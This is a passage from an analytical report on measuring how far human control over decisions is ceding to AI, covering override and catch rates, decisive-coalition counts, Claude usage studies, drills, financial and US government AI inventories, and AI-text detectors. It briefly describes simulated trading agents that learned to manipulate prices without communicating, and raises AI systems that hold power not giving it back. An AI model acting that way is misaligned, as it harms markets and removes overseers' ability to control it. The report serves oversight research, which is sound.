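where b is the share of proposals that are bad, c is the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch, and e is the share of good ones they reject by mistake. Take e as zero for simplicity. If 7 in 100 proposals are bad and reviewers catch them all, the override rate is 7 percent. If 20 in 100 are bad and reviewers catch 7 of those, the rate is again 7 percent, but 13 bad proposals go through.

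Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Both are worth recording, but an override rate can fall because reviewers have stopped checking the recommendations or because the AI has improved, and these call for opposite responses.

The bank could separate them by slipping 50 applications with known faults, along with some sound ones, into the ordinary flow and counting how many of each the officers reject. If they caught 35 of the 50 faulty ones, the catch rate would be 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The sound applications are needed because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test takes staff time, and someone has to make sure that no planted application becomes a real loan. But it measures c directly, and a falling catch rate has few likely explanations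 other than weaker checking, as long as the planted faults stay equally hard to spot.

### Counting decisive coalitions

Careful reviewers are of little use if they no longer have enough votes to decide the outcome. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, approach this problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic concept is the decisive coalition, a group able to settle an outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

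Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, the number of ways to choose three people from five. If AI systems take over some of the seats, the ten divide as follows:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
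| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member removes six of the all-human coalitions and the third removes only one. But the third matters more in practice, because after that the human members cannot pass anything by themselves, even when they all agree. A count of AI seats would rise by one each time.

The committee always has ten minimal coalitions of three members here, so the change shows up only in their composition. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which people lose their seats and nobody replaces them. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, any two can carry a vote, and only three minimal coalitions remain. The size and number of the coalitions change, while their composition stays entirely human.

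The table probably understates the power of AI members, because it treats them as independent. Two AI members running the same model may nearly always vote together. Suppose they do, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The three people agree, and win, in a quarter of the votes. In the rest they split two to one and the AI pair decides the result, so the pair settles 75 percent of the votes with 40 percent of the seats. An analyst would need voting records as well as the membership list to detect this.

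Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which uses the same concept in a different setting, defines the only member of a one-member decisive coalition as a dictator, but the last coalition in the RAND model could have more members. A committee of five that can adopt proposals only unanimously, for example, has a single minimal coalition consisting of all five. The end state is a useful fixed point from which to measure distance, but the number of coalitions only shows how concentrated power is. Monitors would have to check who belongs to the last coalition before treating it as a loss of human control.

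### When AI chooses the options

If all five seats stay human but an AI system cuts forty proposals to a shortlist of three, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three humans. If the AI drops the proposal that all five members would have ranked first, they may adopt another one five to none, and the meeting's record will look like perfect human control.

Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate pathway, which they call AI agenda control. They recommend that researchers design benchmarks to measure when AI shapes the alternatives that reach human decision-makers. Boudreaux calls the loss "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI left out. RAND is developing what it calls agency audits, which would assess how human decision-making changes when organisations deploy a new model.

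Coalition counts can detect agenda control if they cover the whole process instead of just the vote. Each of the forty proposals passes only if the AI lets it through and three members support it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the AI and three members. The same committee therefore looks fully human or fully dependent on AI, according to whether the analyst thinks the decision begins with the vote or the screening. To choose correctly, the analyst has to know that the AI screens proposals.

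Checking the quality of the screening takes more work. Staff could review a random sample of the original proposals without AI and see how often they would have shortlisted a proposal the AI had rejected. That is impossible when the AI writes the options itself, since there are no rejected proposals to inspect. The remaining test is to have people draw up their own options before they see the AI's. Boudreaux does this when he uses a chatbot, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

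### What conversations with Claude show

No government collects data on these five quantities across the economy, but AI companies hold detailed records of their own customers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest study of such records, covering 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for these outcomes. A user who repeatedly asks Claude to decide whether he is a good person would count, whether or not he accepts its answer.

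The researchers used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". No one read the conversations without the users' permission. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a loose standard, because the scale has only four levels and a model that always confused "mild" with "moderate" would meet it.

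Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. In 0.018 percent of all conversations, the transcript suggested that a user had done something against their own values, such as sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. This figure is a lower bound, because most people who regret a message presumably don't tell the chatbot.

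To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, though it stayed below 10 percent. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the increase, since rates also rose within those subjects. As with hospital samples, selection could also contribute to the rise, because the people who choose to rate a conversation may have changed over the year, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

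Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average only where users had acted against their values or judgment, and those users often expressed regret. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor indicator of control, and satisfaction might even rise as control declined.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study tests little of the earlier paper's argument. Each rating covers one person in one conversation, so none of the ratings would change if a firm replaced its whole planning department with AI.

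Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation at work. It covers Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped. Run length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is a weak proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

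New users let Claude Code run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. An indicator based on approvals would therefore show a loss of control, while one based on interruptions would show a gain. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, although only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also covers only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions were using the tool about five times a day or more and may have been unusual from the start.

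People also supervised difficult work less. Some human involvement was visible in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, 67 percent on complex ones, and 73 percent overall. Anthropic often cannot see what its customers do with an agent's output, so it may have missed some human checks.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts succeeded more often. In this setting, people who delegate more of the work seem to understand it better.

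All 400,000 sessions were interactive, with a person present to give instructions. Anthropic left out automated use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Human control is probably weakest there, so the 70 percent figure is likely too high for Claude Code as a whole.

Other classifications of the same company's users produce different results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November 2025, people worked together with Claude in 52 percent of conversations and handed tasks over in 45 percent. Anthropic has since described work by Stanford researchers who found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. People still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. The human share of work with Claude can correctly be put at 20, 52,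 70 or nearly 75 percent, depending on what researchers count. A monitoring system would have to choose one definition and keep it for years. It would also need the same data from other AI companies, and Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so that others can repeat the measurement.

### Where thresholds could come from

Researchers studying human control over AI have no record of past crises like the one financial supervisors used, and no long safe period like the Holocene. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of critical thresholds among the open questions.

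In an economic model described by MIT, people put less effort into learning when AI agents give them good answers. Their learning also maintains the knowledge everyone shares, so very accurate AI can leave society worse off than moderately accurate AI. The model has a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge, which is a reason to watch how much people still learn for themselves. But no one has measured that stock or knows whether a real tipping point exists, or where it would be.

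The decision rule is a more practical source. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Setting these minimums requires no record of past disasters, because anyone can calculate from the voting rule when people lose the power to decide. The wording must be precise, however. One version might require that people can always decide without AI, and another that AI can never decide without people. In the five-member committee with majority voting, both versions allow up to two AI members. If decisions need four votes, the first version allows only one AI member and the second allows up to three. With two or three AI members, neither people nor AI could then adopt anything alone, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a deadlock would do.

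An organisation could also meet a floor on human votes on paper by filling the human seats with people who approve everything. Requiring them to catch a minimum share of planted errors would make this harder. The floor would still protect only the final choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, argues that democracies cannot hand over that choice, agenda-setting or the forming of the public will without undermining what makes these functions worthwhile.

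Boudreaux puts more weight on the direction of change than on any particular level. Trends are easier to defend than thresholds when nobody knows where the danger begins. But an alarm that responds only to rapid change would miss steady change, just as the credit gap misses steady growth in credit.

### Testing reversibility with drills

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the relevant expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. A drill would give better evidence of this than asking managers, who have little reason to admit that their organisation couldn't do it.

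In a drill at the bank, managers might pick a week at random and, without warning anyone, withhold the model's output for a sample of applications. Officers would decide those cases from the original documents, and a second team, also working without the model, would check a share of the decisions. The bank would then record how many cases each officer finished, how many decisions the checkers would reverse, and which cases stalled because the necessary information existed only inside the model. Repeating the drill every year would show whether the bank's capacity to decide applications without the model is shrinking.

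The bank could also use the results to calculate the minimum number of trained staff it needs. Suppose the drill confirms that five officers can decide 300 of the 2,000 weekly applications. If the model failed, the backlog would grow by 1,700 a week. If the bank could tolerate a backlog of 4,000, it would have a little over two weeks to find more staff. If training new officers takes twelve weeks, the delegation of lending decisions to the model is not reversible in practice. To keep the backlog under 4,000 for twelve weeks, the bank would need 28 trained people, each deciding 60 applications a week, to handle about 1,670 a week in total. Most of them could do other work in the meantime, as long as they practised often enough to stay competent.

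Reversing a delegation is different from undoing an action. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about single mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether a company that delegates work to agents still employs people who can do that work.

Drills also have limits. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of agency might become permanent: people may lack the skills to take over again, removing AI from many connected systems may cost too much, and AI systems that hold power may not give it back. A drill tests the first well and the second partly, but it cannot test the third, because the people running the drill can still switch the system off. A bank that runs a drill alone may also be counting on hiring officers from its competitors in an emergency, which would fail if those competitors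 had dismissed theirs too.

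## Measuring AI delegation in finance and public administration

One bank can run a drill on its own, but measuring delegation across a sector requires an authority that can make every organisation report. Finance and public administration are the easiest places to start, because supervisors can order banks to hand over records and legislatures can order government agencies to publish what they use. Authorities in both sectors have begun to collect data on AI, but so far they mostly record who uses it and for what purpose, which reveals little about control.

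### What financial authorities collect

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) gives the fullest account of what these authorities know. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote the report at the request of South Africa, then president of the G20 group of large economies. In early 2025 the Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

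A large majority of the supervisors surveyed collect data on AI adoption, usually by sending firms a questionnaire. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none collect it more often. Most of these data collections are voluntary for firms, and only just over half of the supervisors who collect data publish totals. Some supervisors use the definition of AI in EU law or the OECD's, others use their own, and a few have none. Banks that buy a model and then modify it also report it inconsistently, some as a third-party model and others as their own. Similarly, a strain of bacteria can count as resistant under one set of cut-offs and susceptible under another.

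The Board proposes indicators that authorities could use, and distinguishes direct ones from proxies. Those that bear on delegation are:

| Target | Direct indicators | Proxy indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance; share of institutions using AI, by size | AI patents; AI-related jobs; technology spending |
| Autonomy | How far firms rely on automated decisions, and where people still take part | None listed |
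| Market correlation | None available | Number of firms using each common model; statistical links between AI use and price swings; autonomy of the models in key markets |

Proxies for adoption are inexpensive to collect, and some are updated often. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services, but its sample unevenly covers the largest financial institutions, whose decisions matter most for stability. Patents seem to be a worse proxy. AI's share of patent applications by the largest American banks grew for most of the past decade, then levelled off over the last three years while generative AI was spreading through the industry, so anyone who relied on patents would have concluded that adoption was slowing.

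None of the indicators measures whether people could take decisions back from AI systems. The closest one compares the cost and performance of rival AI services. It would show how easily a bank could switch suppliers, but an AI system would still be making the decisions after the switch.

### Interaction between models

Financial supervisors worry more about many models reacting in the same way at once than about a single bad model. Direct indicators of this risk, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests, "are not currently available", according to the Financial Stability Board. Few of its members collect any data on the subject.

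A hypothetical example shows why reports from individual firms cannot fill the gap. Twenty funds each run a trading model that sells heavily on 10 days in every 100. If the models act independently, at least half the funds will sell heavily on the same day about once in 140,000 trading days, or more than 500 years. If all twenty funds run the same model on the same data, they will all sell heavily on the same 10 days in every 100. Each fund's record looks the same in both cases, so a supervisor who reads the records separately cannot tell whether the market is stable or dangerous.

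The Board suggests counting how many funds use each model because this would help indicate how similarly the funds might trade. The count is only a proxy, since two funds can give the same model different instructions, and different models trained on similar data may behave alike. A supervisor could measure this similarity more directly by sending every fund's model the same invented market news and comparing the resulting orders.

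Outages also provide some evidence. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. Since an outage usually starts for reasons unrelated to share prices, a change in trading while it lasts is fairly good evidence that investors rely on the tool, but it does not show whether they had been trading in the same direction.

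The other approach is simulation. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying *Financial Times* reporting, describes a Wharton business school study in which simulated trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by reacting to one another, without communicating. The Bank of England is also running simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that they focus on herding, when many traders make the same move together, and that deputy governor Sarah Breeden described them to Parliament in April in answer to the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when several AI agents respond to similar information. Simulations can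 show under what conditions herding is possible, but supervisors would still need real market data to know whether those conditions hold.

### Autonomy in British finance

Britain has one of the longest-running surveys of AI in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them answered the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on AI agents.

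Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed agents and another 14 percent planned to within a year. The survey sorted the agents by how much they may do alone:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

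The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Press coverage concentrated on the last row, which is the weakest number in the table. Its 2 percent represents only two of the 105 firms. The firms were not randomly sampled, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent.

The second row may matter more for delegation. Nearly half of the firms have agents that follow predefined rules, and if the rules are broad enough, such an agent can settle thousands of cases without anyone looking at them. How much these firms have delegated depends on what the rules allow, which the published shares do not show.

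The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms, also reported a figure of 2 percent, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making. The later 2 percent is a share of firms, so the two figures don't show whether autonomy changed over the two years. Suppose 100 firms have ten AI systems each, and 20 of the 1,000 systems are fully autonomous. That is 2 percent of systems. If two firms own all 20, then 2 percent of firms have a fully autonomous system, but if 20 firms own one each, 20 percent do.

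The two surveys also counted different technologies. The 2024 shares covered every kind of AI. The most common was gradient boosting, an older method of making predictions from tables of data, with 32 percent of uses. The 2026 shares cover only agents, so the 2026 table would omit a filter that blocks suspicious card payments, even though that filter may make more decisions without human approval than any agent in the bank.

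Another figure in the 2024 results is easy to misread. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 percent of uses, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". A semi-autonomous system makes many decisions itself but leaves critical or ambiguous cases to people. Read literally, the phrase means 24 percent of the 55 percent, or about 13 percent of all uses, but it could also mean 24 percent of all uses.

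Counting firms gives a small credit broker the same weight as a global bank. In 2024 the median firm had nine AI uses, compared with 39 among large British banks and 49 among large international ones. The overall adoption rate also weights all firms equally. It rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2026, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys. The rate will soon be of little use for tracking growth in delegation, because once nearly every firm uses AI it can hardly rise further, however much more each firm delegates.

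The answers are more reassuring for the most sensitive decisions. No more than 9 percent of firms were using agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. 凤凰网 adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Such a rule establishes who has the final word, but a supervisor would also want to know how often traders reject the AI's suggestions and whether they are right when they do.

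Firms and regulators have begun to doubt that human checks can keep up with AI. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 firms told the Bank of England that keeping a "human in the loop" was breaking down as AI spread into core processes. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Breeden has since told a central bankers' forum that financial rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and she questioned relying on a person to check everything an agent does. In the 2026 survey, 94 percent of the firms that answered in full had a company-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reviewed them periodically.

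The Financial Stability Board (2026) followed its monitoring report in June with a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight, explainability and model performance management among them. If firms adopt these practices, supervisors will have more to inspect. But the practices are advice to individual firms, and a measure of interaction between firms is still missing.

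### The US inventory of AI uses

Governments can order their own agencies to publish information, which gives them one advantage over financial supervisors. In the United States, federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets the rules for the latest round. Each entry in the inventory is a "use case", which the guidance defines as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Plans, pilots and working systems all count, as do systems retired since the previous year.

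An entry has up to 32 fields. Every agency describes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, its supplier and the data behind it, and states whether the system uses personal information or demographic variables. Agencies must answer nine more questions about any working system they class as "high-impact", including whether anyone tested it before deployment, whether its operators receive training, whether it has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. Agencies do not have to report how many cases a system handles, how often officials overrule it or how many staff could do the work without it.

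The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report their AI, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies may withhold entries from the public version where the law allows, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

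A rule meant to save paperwork creates a less obvious gap. For 20 common uses of AI, an agency only has to certify once that it has them, unless a particular use is high-impact. The list includes sorting incoming email by priority, summarising long reports, choosing news articles for staff and writing first drafts. Each of these can affect which facts and options reach an official. More than three-quarters of the biggest agencies said they had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

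Britain and the Netherlands also have public registers of the algorithms their governments use. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments describe how often they use a tool and what officials decide or review. The Dutch algorithm register includes a description of human intervention. These free-text descriptions are hard to add up across a government, but they come closer to measuring delegation than any of the American fields do.

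### How fast is government use growing?

The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop puts the 2024 total at 2,133, which makes the growth 69 percent. Only 1,818 of the uses listed in 2025 were pilots or working systems.

Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to include research projects it had left out before. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or by 51 percent. The same year's data therefore yield growth rates of 51, 69 and 105 percent, and even the lowest partly reflects reporting changes at other agencies.

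The number of uses that agencies class as high-impact rose from about 340 in 2024 to about 430 in 2025, though their share of all uses fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that agencies are being more careful. NASA's entries also distort the 2025 share, because only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the share would have been nearly 14 percent. The definition of high-impact changed between the two years as well.

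A more serious problem is that, under that definition, a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. In 110 cases, agencies presumed a use was high-impact and then decided it was not, often because they judged that it failed this test. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

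Friedler's question would also be harder to evade. If an official signs every decision, an agency can argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis and the AI only advises. Whether that is true depends on how carefully the official checks the advice, which the inventory does not measure. An agency could therefore avoid the extra questions even for a system whose advice officials always follow.

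### Finding the missing entries

Agencies compile the inventory themselves, and outsiders have no complete list to compare it with. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that some offices are unsure what to report, and that nobody can follow some entries from year to year because they lack a stable identifier. It also finds that the inventory leaves out AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department describes its inventory as incomplete because legal restrictions prevent it from sharing some information. The FBI, which is part of the department, listed 50 uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier.

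An auditor could estimate the number of missing entries with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose an agency's inventory lists 300 AI systems. The auditor searches the agency's contracts separately, finds 100 systems that should be in the inventory, and sees that it includes 60 of them. The estimate is

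total systems = (listed in inventory × found in contracts) / found in both = (300 × 100) / 60 = 500,

so about 200 are missing. This assumes that a system in the contracts is no more likely than any other to be in the inventory. In practice, an official who handles a large contract is probably more likely to report the system, and a tool that staff built themselves may appear in neither place. Both would make the true number higher than 500. The auditor would still have an estimate of surveillance coverage, which a longer inventory does not provide.

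### Why counting systems does not count decisions

Even a complete inventory of AI systems would be a poor measure of how much an agency has delegated. Suppose one of an agency's ten AI systems settles a million benefit claims a year and the other nine settle 1,000 cases each. If the agency retires five of the small systems, its count halves, but the number of AI decisions falls by only about 0.5%. If it extends the large system to a second million claims, the number of decisions nearly doubles while the count stays the same. The count can also rise with no new delegation, for example when a manager splits one entry into three.

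NASA has the second-longest list of AI uses in the federal government, but most of them are research tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a shorter list but more high-impact uses than any other agency, so its list probably matters more to someone concerned about delegation.

Agencies could fix this cheaply by adding two annual counts to each entry: cases in which the system gave advice and cases it settled without a person. Most case-management software already records who closed a file. Agencies could then add entries together within one type of decision, but should keep different types, such as parking fines and asylum claims, separate.

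### What a 1 percent overrule rate can mean

Suppose an agency now publishes the fuller figures. It decided 100,000 cases last year with AI advice, and its officials overruled the AI in 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. Like the bank's override rate, this could reflect accurate advice or rubber-stamping. If for the moment every overruled case was a real error, the rate fits all of these situations:

| Share of AI errors that officials catch | AI errors | Errors overruled | Errors that stand |
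|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |

In the first row, the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its supervisors catch every error. In the last row, it is wrong in 20 percent of cases and almost nobody notices. Agencies in both situations could truthfully report that they trained their operators, that a person approves every decision and that applicants can appeal.

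As at the bank, planted errors would tell these situations apart. If the agency hid 200 of them among the 100,000 cases, officials in the first row would catch all 200. With a catch rate of 10 percent they would catch about 20, and chance would rarely take the result outside the range from 12 to 28, so nobody could confuse the two. The agency could then estimate how many real errors slipped through:

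errors that stand = errors overruled × (1 − c) / c,

where c is the catch rate. With c at 0.1, this gives 1,000 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every overruled case was a real error. If officials also reject half a percent of sound advice by mistake, then with the same catch rate and 1,000 overrulings, about 526 of the overruled cases were real errors and 474 were mistakes by the officials. The AI then made about 5,260 errors, and officials missed roughly 4,740 of them. This small rate of mistaken rejections nearly halves the estimate because sound cases are so numerous. The agency would have to plant many sound cases to measure the rate properly, since it amounts to only one case in 200.

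Planting works only if the false cases resemble the errors the AI makes. An obvious mistake, such as a birth date in the future, would make the catch rate look too high. The agency can check this by taking a random sample of approved cases and having a second team decide them without seeing the AI's advice. In the first row of the table, a sample of 1,000 would contain no wrong decisions. In the 10 percent row, 9,000 of the 99,000 approved decisions are wrong, so the sample would contain about 91. This method finds real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant, but it needs 1,000 full reviews. Also, where the law leaves room for judgement, two careful officials may disagree without either being wrong. The agency would first need to know how often two teams working without AI disagree in this way.

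A supervisor or a national auditor should choose the cases for both tests, because an agency that chooses its own cases can pick easy ones.

### Indicators for the two sectors

| Sector | Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Collected now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Share of firms with agents at each level of autonomy | How many firms let AI act alone | Firms | Yes, in Britain in 2026 |
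| Finance | Loans, payments and trades settled without a person | How many decisions AI makes | Firms' transaction records | Not in the published British results |
| Finance | Number of firms using each common model | Risk that models react alike | Firms and AI suppliers | In part, by a few authorities |
| Finance | Models' responses to the same invented market news | Whether models do react alike | Nobody yet; supervisors would have to run the test | No |
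| Administration | Number of AI uses, by agency and stage | How widely agencies use AI | Agencies | Yes, yearly in the US, without defence and intelligence |
| Administration | Cases advised on and cases settled by AI | How many decisions AI influences or makes | Agencies' case-management systems | Not in the US inventory |
| Administration | Overrule rate together with the catch rate for planted errors | Whether officials really check | Agencies for the first; auditors would have to test the second | Not in the US inventory |
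| Both | Cases that staff can decide in a week without AI | Whether people could take decisions back | Nobody until someone runs a drill | Not in the British results or the US inventory |

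## Measuring AI delegation in media and defence

US government agencies have to file inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, and newspapers and music services have no such requirement. Outsiders therefore have to infer most of what they know about delegation in these sectors from outputs such as published articles, uploaded songs and reported air strikes.

### Production, consumption and selection

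AI's role in a news site can be measured by its share of the articles produced, of the time people spend reading, or of the choices about what they see. Suppose AI writes 60 percent of a site's articles, but readers spend only 5 percent of their time on them, and a recommendation system picks 80 percent of all the articles readers open. AI's share of production is the easiest of the three to measure from outside and probably matters least for human control.

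In music, AI's share of production already differs greatly from its share of consumption. Deezer, a French streaming service with its own AI detector, was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or about 34 percent of uploads (Deezer, 2025). A later count was about 75,000 a day, or 44 percent (The Decoder, *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*). Both counts imply that other uploads stayed at roughly 95,000 to 97,000 a day, so AI tracks seem to have added to human music rather than replaced it. In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up more than half of uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer press release).

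Yet these tracks draw only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Many of those streams have no listener, because fraudsters use software to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, real people listening to AI music would account for 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

The low figure doesn't measure what listeners want, because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, so most users would have to search for them. A service that recommended them freely would probably record more listening. Deezer's chief executive told The Decoder that 43 percent of people who switch from other services already have at least one AI track in their playlists. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the AI-made share of popular content as an indicator. Deezer's numbers support limiting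 the indicator to popular content, but they also show that a platform can change it by changing one recommendation rule.

### How false positives inflate a low share

Few publishers say which articles AI wrote, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in a text whether AI produced it. The share of texts that a detector flags follows the same formula as a bank's override rate:

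flagged share = sd + (1 − s)f,

where s is the true AI share, d is the share of AI texts it catches, and f is the share of human texts it flags by mistake.

The search-marketing firm Graphite measured both d and f for a detector it used on the web. According to *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, the detector caught 99.4 percent of AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human ones. If AI had written 200 of 10,000 articles, or 2 percent, the detector would flag 199 of those and about 412 of the 9,800 human articles. The reported share would be 6.1 percent, three times the true share, and two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would report 2.1 percent. False positives matter much less when AI text is common. If AI had written half of the articles, the first detector would report 51.8 percent.

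Researchers can correct the result by turning the formula round:

s = (flagged share − f) / (d − f).

This gives the true 2 percent in the example, but only if f is right for the material. A researcher who believed f was 1 percent would calculate 5.2 percent.

Mistakes of this kind are likely, because makers usually test detectors on tidy collections of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of the Pangram detector to flag 1 percent of human texts in such a collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text online. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. A newer commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, so the open version's flags were almost certainly errors.

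### Audits of newspapers and the web

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest newspaper audit. The audit used Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1 percent.

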